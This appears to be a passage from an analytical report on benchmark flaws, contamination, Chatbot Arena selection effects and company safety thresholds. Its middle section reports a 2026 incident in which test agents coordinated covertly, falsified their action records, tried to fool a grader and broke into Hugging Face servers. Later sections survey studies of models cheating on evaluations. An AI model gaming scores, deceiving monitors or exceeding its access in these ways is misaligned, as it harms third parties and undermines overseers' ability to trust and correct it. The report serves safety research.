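They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of all the tasks, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. For instance, one test checks for a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

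The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model found hard, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If those 82 were impossible and the other 418 were sound, the highest score possible without cheating would be 83.6%, and the best model was already within three points of that. So the slowdown in early 2026 probably came largely from flaws in the test. A forecaster who took it for a slowdown in programming ability would have made the same mistake as one who misread the faulty problems in the old FrontierMath.

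GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description never explicitly asked for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and the later version of the software that introduced it, which suggests that it recalled the published release notes from its training.

OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by using GPT-5 to prompt three models about every task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could change its approach. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original repair exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced, word for word, a programmer's comment from another repair. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and solution when given little more than its identification number. All three models had evidently been trained on at least some of the tasks. The projects and their repairs are public, and OpenAI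 had warned of contamination when it released the benchmark.

Faulty tests lower a score and contamination raises it, so a plausible score can contain large errors in both directions. For example, a model might solve 400 of the 500 tasks (80%), including 31 of the 82 faulty ones from memory. If memory didn't help it on any other task, it solved 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%. The published score would then be too low, even though memorization added 31 tasks to it.

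OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training, and it stopped reporting scores. Its evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Questioning the models showed that they remember some tasks, and OpenAI found that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but it didn't estimate how many points this adds. The Decoder also points to a possible strategic motive, because calling a benchmark contaminated casts doubt on competitors' scores, especially those of open models. However, OpenAI's evidence covered its own models too, and anyone can check the faults in the tests.

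### SWE-bench Pro lasted five months as the replacement

OpenAI advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, also switched to it. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, one reason to track progress on the benchmark is to ground discussions of AI safety.

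The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents working with a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and stopped recommending the benchmark.

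Broken tasks don't appear to simply hold scores down, because the best model passed many tasks that the reviews counted as broken. Its score of 80.3% means it solved 587 tasks. If only 531 tasks were sound, it must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' stricter count. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little, but the two reviews put only about 30 and 69 tasks in that category. The model therefore passed at least 26 or 36 tasks, depending on the review, whose main fault was a hidden requirement, missing information or a misleading description. OpenAI's account doesn't establish why. The model may have remembered the solutions or learned from practice to guess what the tests would require, or the reviewers may have been too severe.

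Both audits matter for safety because, as OpenAI acknowledges, flawed tests can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to use. Tests that reject correct repairs make a rule-out argument look sounder than it is. But by mid-2026 models scored far too high on SWE-bench for anyone to argue that they were safe because they failed it, so the flaws did more lasting damage to forecasts. Progress appeared to have slowed on SWE-bench Verified and to be extremely fast on SWE-bench Pro, and neither benchmark measured the pace reliably.

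*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which were highly saturated. Developers have moved to newer coding tests. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examines the scores that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published in a single week on one of these, DeepSWE. The scores ranged from 67.4% to 75.4%, but the companies had copied some of their competitors' figures from other sources instead of running every model under the same conditions. On another test, AutomationBench, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 26.9% and Meta gave it 50.3%. Marie suspects differences in the harness, the scoring or the version of the test. When two scores for the same model differ this much, a lead of a few points is not meaningful evidence that one model is better than another.

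### What the maintainers would have accepted

Even a sound test checks only what its writer thought to test. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

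Maintainers also disagree with one another, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated 68% as full marks, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than under the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed those tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem.

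The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. So METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have narrowed since.

Forecasters need to know whether the gap is stable. A constant gap would mean that models reach a given level of usefulness later than their scores suggest, while a growing one would mean that the scores also exaggerate the pace of improvement. METR found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that set a record when they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. This is weak evidence that test scores overstate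 the rate of improvement, though there is strong evidence that they overstate usefulness. METR advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several.

The gap matters less for takeover risk than for ordinary use. A software project has to maintain its code for years, but an escaped AI system only needs code that runs, so many patches with poor style would be good enough. For the research route, the result is mildly reassuring because people caught faults that the tests had missed. But those faults were accidental, and a model trying to sabotage its successor would make deliberate faults harder to find.

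### Three reasons a score can rise

When the harness stays the same, a newer model may score higher for three reasons, which have different implications for risk.

| Cause | What the model has gained | Where else its scores should rise | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ability | General skill at understanding and changing software | Unfamiliar kinds of programming work | Test it on work unlike the benchmark |
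| Contamination | Memory of particular tasks or solutions | Nowhere | Use tasks written after its training; try to make it recite solutions |
| Practice on the task type | Skill at one kind of task and its format | New tasks of the same kind | Give all models the same practice and test again |

Contamination is hard to rule out completely. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes several ways test material can reach a model unnoticed. For example, a search for matching text misses a paraphrased question, and a new dataset may derive from an old benchmark without copying it word for word.

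Developers usually give models practice deliberately, and they can do so without any contamination. When Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench, they also released 19,000 training tasks of almost the same kind from 37 other projects, with no overlap in code. More recently, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks for AI agents with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A check like this can keep the answers out of training, but the model still practises on the 1,535 tasks.

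Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found a way to measure the effect of practice. They took 56 models and divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later. Around that time, developers had begun to describe methods such as adding material in question-and-answer form to the early stages of training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then compared older and newer models that had used the same amount of computing power in training, by fitting this formula:

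A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the model's score and C is the computing power used to train it. Below the threshold c, the model only guesses and scores r. Above c, its score rises at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

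Next they gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, which gained only a little, and θ fell to nearly zero on both tests. This suggests that the newer models had led because they had already trained on similar material.

Memorised answers could have produced a similar lead, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also changed the format of some tests. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, usually test which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models had no lead in that format, but they pulled ahead when the same questions appeared as multiple choice with all the options listed. On MMLU, their lead disappeared without the multiple-choice format. A model that had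 memorised the answers should have done well in either format, so the newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice rather than more knowledgeable.

Practice also affects rankings. After the 56 models received equal training, their GSM8K rankings shifted by 7.7 positions on average, and one model moved by 21.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard such practice as cheating. As with training on mathematics problems, the skill is real but may not extend to the other abilities a takeover would need. The older models' results are more worrying, because some that had scored no better than guessing gained more than ten points after a little extra training. Their original scores had hidden an ability that was easy to bring out. A rule-out argument is therefore safer if the model still fails after practising the task.

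Outsiders can't use this method on the strongest coding models, because it requires retraining them and the companies keep their weights secret. Nobody can say exactly how much of the rise from 1.96% to 80.9% came from each cause, and the two figures also come from different sets of tasks. Real ability must account for a large part of it, since METR's time horizons rose greatly over the same period on tasks that are mostly private. Contamination probably affected the last few points most, because the remaining tasks were hard to pass without inside knowledge.

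### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Visitors make up their own questions, so a developer can't simply train on a fixed list of answers. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that billions of dollars of investment came to depend partly on Arena scores.

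The Arena's operators calculate scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a method also used to rank sports players. Each model i has a strength π, and the probability that it beats model j is

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The method finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can compare two models that were never paired with each other, as long as both were paired with some of the same models. The published scores use a scale like chess ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time and one with a 400-point lead wins about 91%.

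In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a high Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the model people could download. Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the Arena before the release, and that Google had tested 10 in the first three months of the year. The Arena's operators published scores only for versions that developers released, so a developer could test many versions and keep the disappointing results private.

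### The best of 27 equal models

Testing many versions raises the published score even if all of them are equally good, because votes are noisy. Suppose each version's measured score is its true score plus an independent, normally distributed error. A single version has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one of 27 versions does so is about 46%. On average, the highest-scoring of the 27 appears 2.0 standard errors better than it is.

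If there are no ties, the standard error of a model's score against evenly matched opponents of known strength is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. The operators used to publish a score after 2,000 votes, when the standard error would be about 8 points.

| Equally good versions tested | Expected gain from picking the best, in standard errors | In Arena points after 2,000 votes |
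|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 18 |

Choosing the model with the highest noisy score partly selects for luck, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. A 16-point lead on Chatbot Arena corresponds to winning only 52% of head-to-head votes, but it can matter in a crowded ranking. When Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. In a review cited by Ulurmak and Kurban, only one in six benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so readers often can't tell whether such a lead is noise.

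If the versions differ in quality, some of the gain is real. Suppose true quality and random error each have a standard deviation of 8 points across versions. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of 11.3 points, and the best of the 27 versions scores about 23 points above the average. By the formula for the regressional effect, half of that lead is real and half is luck.

### The operators' reply

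*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena, which runs the Arena, rejects several of these criticisms. LMArena points out that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, and that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows. It also says, correctly, that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. A 17-point difference is what one would expect from chance. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because developers who enter many versions are exploiting such chance differences.

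LMArena estimates a gain of around 11 points from testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 or so points from the simple calculation above. Simulations by Singh and colleagues gave much larger but inconsistent gains, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objects that they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. For ten versions to yield a 100-point gain, their measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. That is eight times the noise after 2,000 votes, so nearly all of the gain would reflect real differences between the versions.

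LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as new votes come in, which is true, but it happens gradually. If all votes count equally, a model that gained 16 points by luck over its first 2,000 votes still has 8 of those points after 2,000 more. LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, for example to three.

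The remaining disagreement is about what a better score means. LMArena welcomes developers using the Arena to find their best model, but the version voters like best may not be the most capable. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on equal amounts of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it taken from Arena conversations. An AI judge then compared each copy's answers to 500 Arena questions with those of a fixed opponent. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the 30% copy won 42.7% and the 70% copy won 49.9%. On MMLU, the two copies trained on Arena data did slightly worse than the one without it.

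This is again practice on the task type, and it benefits the companies with the most access to Arena conversations. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. Changing the questions doesn't fully prevent contamination, since 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word the following month. LMArena replies that a fixed set of questions with an AI judge is not the Arena, which is a fair objection to the size of the effect, though its direction is probably the same. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because many of the paper's contributors work for Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena was defending its own ranking.

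No step toward takeover requires winning such votes. As with HealthBench, the closest connection to takeover risk is the trust a system might gain, which the score doesn't measure.

The selection effect itself matters more for safety, because it can lower scores as easily as raise them. Suppose a developer has 27 equally capable versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 50% on a dangerous-capability test of 100 independent tasks. The standard error is 5 percentage points, so the lowest-scoring version will score about 40% on average. A developer who releases that version because it looks safest will report a score about ten points too low without falsifying anything. Retesting the chosen version on new tasks removes this bias.

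## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack: when the model under test pursues the score

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test of hacking ability on tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The models under test were trying to change their own scores, whereas on SWE-bench and Chatbot Arena the changes had come from developers and their training methods.

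### How training rewards a shortcut

Reward hacking was well known by then. In 2025 METR reported that leading models did it in METR's own tests. One model was asked to make a program run faster. It found the answer the scoring system had already computed and returned that.

Training on automatically scored tasks can teach this habit. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The program usually checks only the result, so a shortcut that produces the right result gets the same reward as doing the task as intended.

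A simple case shows how fast this can go. Let a be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds and b the chance that a shortcut does. If the developer trains the model only on its successful attempts, each round changes the odds of a shortcut (the number of shortcuts per honest attempt) like this:

new odds = old odds × b / a

Suppose 1% of attempts use a shortcut that works 80% of the time. After three rounds, shortcuts make up about 4% of attempts if honest attempts work half the time, and about 84% if honest attempts work only 10% of the time. If the task is impossible to do honestly, every successful attempt uses the shortcut, so the share reaches 100% after one round.

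A checker that withholds the reward when it catches a shortcut lowers b. In the 10% case, it would have to catch seven out of eight shortcuts to stop their share from growing. On an impossible task, even catching 99% isn't enough, because the remaining 1% are still the only attempts that earn a reward. Real training mixes many tasks and can punish shortcuts as well as withhold the reward. Both slow the growth, but the danger clearly comes from broken tasks.

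OpenAI's technical report on the attack describes this happening in the training of the models involved. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. Another had to give a social-media post a particular time, though the site offered no way to set one. It took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time from there, which also earned a reward. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that cheating had become more common as training went on.

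The habit of leaving messages also began in training. On 12 May an agent couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a note in a shared software store asking other agents to upload the file. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they generalised from that to improvised channels. Outside investigators have not checked this explanation.

### A test with impossible tasks

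The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks. In each, the agent has to reach the flag through one particular weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have and let some agents work for days.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the weaknesses do not allow the attack the task asks for, which makes those tasks impossible. OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

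OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the software store to pass messages. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic took the store offline. OpenAI replaced it, fixed the vulnerabilities it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

### What the agents did

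The fullest account of the following days is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They base what they say about an agent's beliefs or motives on its written reasoning.

On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the new software store to ask other agents for help. Over the next five days, agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

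Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could have submitted a correct one. They held back because they had read the paper describing the benchmark and inferred that the scorer would check their records to see how they had obtained the flag. They spent the following days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include. According to METR, the agents could have had perfect scores just by submitting the flags.

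The agents were fairly well organised. One with a large budget became a coordinator and issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It assigned others to swap the target software for an easier version, falsify records and interfere with the grading. Agents with little time left volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, so that others could learn how the scoring worked.

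On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers, and hundreds had dropped other projects to join in. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, and investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

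OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. These figures are rough because an AI model classified the agents, nobody checked its work closely, and the two motives overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might reveal both a solution and how the scorer had graded it.

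GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did the sorting and much of the other reading. The investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them. They noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and in one case it did not say explicitly that an agent's conduct was plainly deceptive. The account may therefore be somewhat too favorable to the agents.

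### A worthless score and an unmeasured ability

If all the agents had submitted the flags they had worked out, they would have scored 100% on ExploitGym, including on the 198 tasks that no model has solved. An agent that helped break into Hugging Face but stopped before submitting anything would have failed its task. The same abilities could have produced a perfect score or a zero, depending on a mistaken belief about the grading and on when the runs ended.

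Neither score would have measured what the agents could do together. ExploitGym tests whether one agent can exploit one known weakness in one program. The attack required agents to find unknown weaknesses, combine them, and divide the work among hundreds of them. Some handed their work to others when their time ran out. METR thinks a similarly capable agent working alone probably could not have reached some of the milestones, even if it ran for a very long time. AISI's simulated network attacks are closer to the real attack, but they tested a single model against a network without defenders.

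Much of this bears on the escape route to takeover, since the agents got out of an isolated environment, set up a base on a computer that someone else was renting, and kept going for days. They also falsified some of their own records, which matters more for the research route, where people depend on such records to check AI systems' work. In about 7% of the records METR examined, an agent had at least once made the record show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to find.

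Hugging Face locked the agents out, so they did not show that they could keep what they had gained. They also didn't have to persuade anyone. One agent considered emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. The attack is strong evidence of hacking and coordination but provides little evidence about the inside route.

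### Score-seeking or a bid for power

OpenAI thinks the models acted without malice and were only trying to solve the test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. On this reading, the attack was an extreme case of a model pursuing its score, which is a familiar fault, and had little to do with seeking power.

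A good deal of evidence supports that. Agents stuck on unsolvable tasks did most of the talking. They directed their deception at the automated scorer and security checks, and METR found very little reasoning about how to deceive people. Agents also volunteered to end their own runs, which makes it hard to describe them as determined to survive.

But agents gave up their runs for the others, which they would not have done if each had cared only about its own score. Some had decided that their own score was already lost, so they sacrificed little, but others wrote of helping their peers or making the group more capable. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure. They also knew that the attack was out of bounds. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one of them reasoned. In all the records, METR found three to six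 agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

Score-seeking can also lead towards takeover even when a model isn't seeking power, because the surest way to get a high score is to control whatever produces it. The agents were already trying to tamper with the grading, and the people who run a grading system will want to stop that. A pure score-seeker should be limited by having no further use for its access once the score is settled, whereas a power-seeking system would keep that access for later.

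To test that difference, an experimenter could give agents the same impossible task but tell them truthfully that the scorer accepts any correct flag. Score-seekers should submit a correct flag and stop. If agents kept collecting credentials, their behavior would need another explanation. The experimenter could also give agents access to something that doesn't help their score but is useful afterwards, such as a login that still works after the test. Another option is to offer them a way to hide from human reviewers that doesn't affect the score.

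Investigators could also examine training records. According to The Decoder, METR wants inquiries into such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Its own investigation covered neither question. It also stopped at 13 July, although agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems over the next six days, when Hugging Face was already closed to them. It would be useful to know what the agents were trying to do in those systems. The investigators also couldn't run experiments on the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

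Score-seeking is the better explanation on the present evidence, if "score" includes other agents' scores. This explanation is less reassuring than OpenAI's description suggests, because the agents were able to deceive people and mostly lacked a reason to.

### How often models cheat

No other case on this scale is publicly known, but cheating on tests is common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines models' behaviour in its hacking tests and defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. All five models examined tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of their runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models didn't cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter more than ability.

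One of AISI's tests was accidentally impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. So a single agent with an impossible task can behave much like the agents in ExploitGym.

The security company Dreadnode ran a larger study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 22 models 23 tasks from Cybench, the benchmark that TakeOverBench uses for cyber-offence. They ran every task under three conditions: no instruction about cheating, a plain instruction not to cheat, and a severe instruction that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. An AI judge and a search program checked each run, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

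| Study | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Runs with an attempt to cheat, rules stated | 7.8–14.1%, depending on the model |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no instruction | Successful runs that involved cheating | 37.1% |
| The same runs | All runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, plain instruction | All runs with an attempt to cheat | 17.8% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, severe instruction | All runs with an attempt to cheat | 8.5% |

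The first two Dreadnode figures describe the same behaviour. Without an instruction, the models passed 41.5% of tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. They passed by cheating in the other 15.4% of all runs, which is 37.1% of the passes. In another 17.6% of runs, a model cheated and still failed.

A bigger reason for the gap between the two studies is that in some of Dreadnode's runs, the agents weren't told not to look up solutions. They had a web search tool, and the tasks came from public contests held between 2022 and 2024, for which people have published solutions. Looking one up spoils the test as a measure of hacking skill, but it isn't clearly misconduct when no rule forbids it. In runs with an instruction against it, the rates were 17.8% and 8.5%, close to what AISI found on tasks with stated rules.

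Earlier audits of Cybench had found much less cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a tool that CAISI, a US government centre, built to search its old test records. Kouremetis and colleagues report that CAISI found cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench logs. Another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis and colleagues object that this study ignored failed attempts, but that can't explain the difference, because their own figure of 37.1% also covers only successful runs. The difference more likely comes from the models, the tools they had and how thoroughly the runs were checked.

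Running time probably matters too. Dreadnode stopped each run after 30 minutes, while some ExploitGym agents worked for days. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. If an agent has a 1% chance of starting to cheat in any given hour, it will cheat in about 0.5% of half-hour runs and 62% of four-day runs. A short test can therefore make a model look much better behaved than it would be on a long assignment.

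The instructions in Dreadnode's study did not lower the share of tasks that models solved honestly, and sometimes raised it. Some models had evidently cheated on tasks they could do, so counting every cheated run as a failure, as the 26.1% figure does, understates their ability. The same problem gave GPT-5.6 Sol three different time horizons.

Even under the severe instruction, eight models passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more with an instruction than without, but each attempted only 23 tasks, so one extra cheating run adds 4.3 percentage points and some of these increases may be chance. The change in method is more worrying, because as instructions became stricter, cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own software, which is closer to what the agents did in July.

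ExploitGym's instructions also said that an agent would fail if it used any weakness other than the specified one. Agents on the message board took this threat seriously and falsified records because of it. A threat of failure may therefore stop some cheating but lead agents to hide the rest, making it less likely that a monitor like Dreadnode's or AISI's will catch it.

### When a low cheating rate becomes the target

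Developers can now compete on cheating rates. The Center for AI Safety released CheatBench, a benchmark of cheating, in October 2026, and the security company Gray Swan followed with a tracker in December. Customers want honest work, so the pressure to lower these rates is mostly useful, but developers can only train against the cheating that somebody detects.

Suppose a model cheats obviously in 9% of its runs and subtly in another 1%. A monitor that catches 95% of obvious cheating and 20% of subtle cheating will report a rate of about 8.8%. The developer then trains the model until the obvious cheating disappears, but the subtle cheating, which often still earns a reward, grows to 5% of runs. In this causal case of Goodhart's law, the reported rate falls to 1% while the true rate only halves, from 10% to 5%, and the monitor misses most of the cheating that remains.

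Models that can tell when they are being tested could also behave well only then. Private tasks help against this, and so do tasks that testers know are impossible, because a model can pass those only by cheating. But a model that learns to spot impossible tasks could decline them and still cheat on hard ones, so testers would have to keep making new impossible tasks that look ordinary.

Asking the model about its behavior is not a reliable substitute. In AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked about it, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The July agents, by contrast, wrote at length about deceiving the scorer and seemed unconcerned that it might read their reasoning. METR suspects this is because OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning. A developer that punished suspicious thoughts to improve its cheating score might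 get models that stop writing them down, leaving investigators of the next incident with much less evidence.

After the attack, OpenAI built its own test of how often models break into systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the models with the instructions and software from one of its customer products cut the rate more than a hundredfold. But a developer can run tens of thousands of agents at once. Even a hundredth of the 1,200 agents on the message board would be twelve, and it took only one agent to start the board and one to find the credentials.

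## Company safety thresholds: when a high score is costly

Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but under a safety policy, a high score can require them to add safeguards. Anthropic based its first policy, in September 2023, on if-then commitments: if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place. In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if it was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the company had added stronger safeguards and confirmed that no more were needed.

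A developer benefits when its model scores below a safety threshold, because a higher score can require stricter safeguards or delay the release. Filters that block dangerous questions also turn away some honest customers, tight security slows staff down, and a delayed release lets competitors gain ground.

Staff can distort results without acting in bad faith. Suppose a fair test would place a model above the threshold four times in five. After an unwelcome high result, staff look for faults in the test and run it again, but they accept the first low result. If they run up to three tests, their chance of getting a low result is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

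### What the policies cover

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each ability it tracks. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

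| Ability or risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Hacking | None | Threshold | Threshold |
| AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| AI systems undermining human control | Threshold for sabotage in high-stakes settings | Under study | Exploratory threshold |
| Persuasion and manipulation | None | None | Threshold |
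| Self-replication | None | Under study | None |

All three companies track AI research, but their thresholds differ. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of improvement. A company that doubled its pace could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold while remaining far below OpenAI's Critical level.

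Anthropic's original list of thresholds included self-replication. In October 2024 the company changed that threshold to a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing but not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that self-replication at the level it had first considered didn't justify those safeguards. The July 2026 list includes neither the threshold nor the checkpoint.

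None of the three frameworks has a threshold for mathematics, medical advice or votes on Chatbot Arena, which is sensible because no route to takeover depends on them. Scores on public coding benchmarks and METR's time horizon don't trigger anything by themselves, although Anthropic's first policy used something similar to a time horizon. Its autonomy test consisted of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, which recent models can often complete. Two of the frameworks also omit persuasion, which is harder to defend because the inside route may depend on it. But existing persuasion tests are so narrow that a company would struggle to tell when a model had crossed such a threshold.

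The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Uuk and colleagues, it lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess and mitigate. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-offence; and harmful manipulation. Because the Code names the harm itself, developers will find it harder to ignore a route to loss of control just because no benchmark covers it. But each developer defines its own risk levels, so it still has some control over what counts as a high score.

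Uuk and colleagues advise regulators against demanding the same standard of evidence for every risk. Evidence about loss of control will tend to look less mature than evidence about risks with simpler causes, even if the danger is as great. Under a uniform standard, a poorly tested danger would get the same treatment as a small one.

### Lowering a reading, or what it costs

Weak testing is the simplest way to get a low score, and at least one company has done it unintentionally. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, including letting the model reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. Anthropic considered a large underestimate unlikely and said it had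 begun to track such gaps. It is only a possibility that a company would weaken a dangerous-capability test on purpose.

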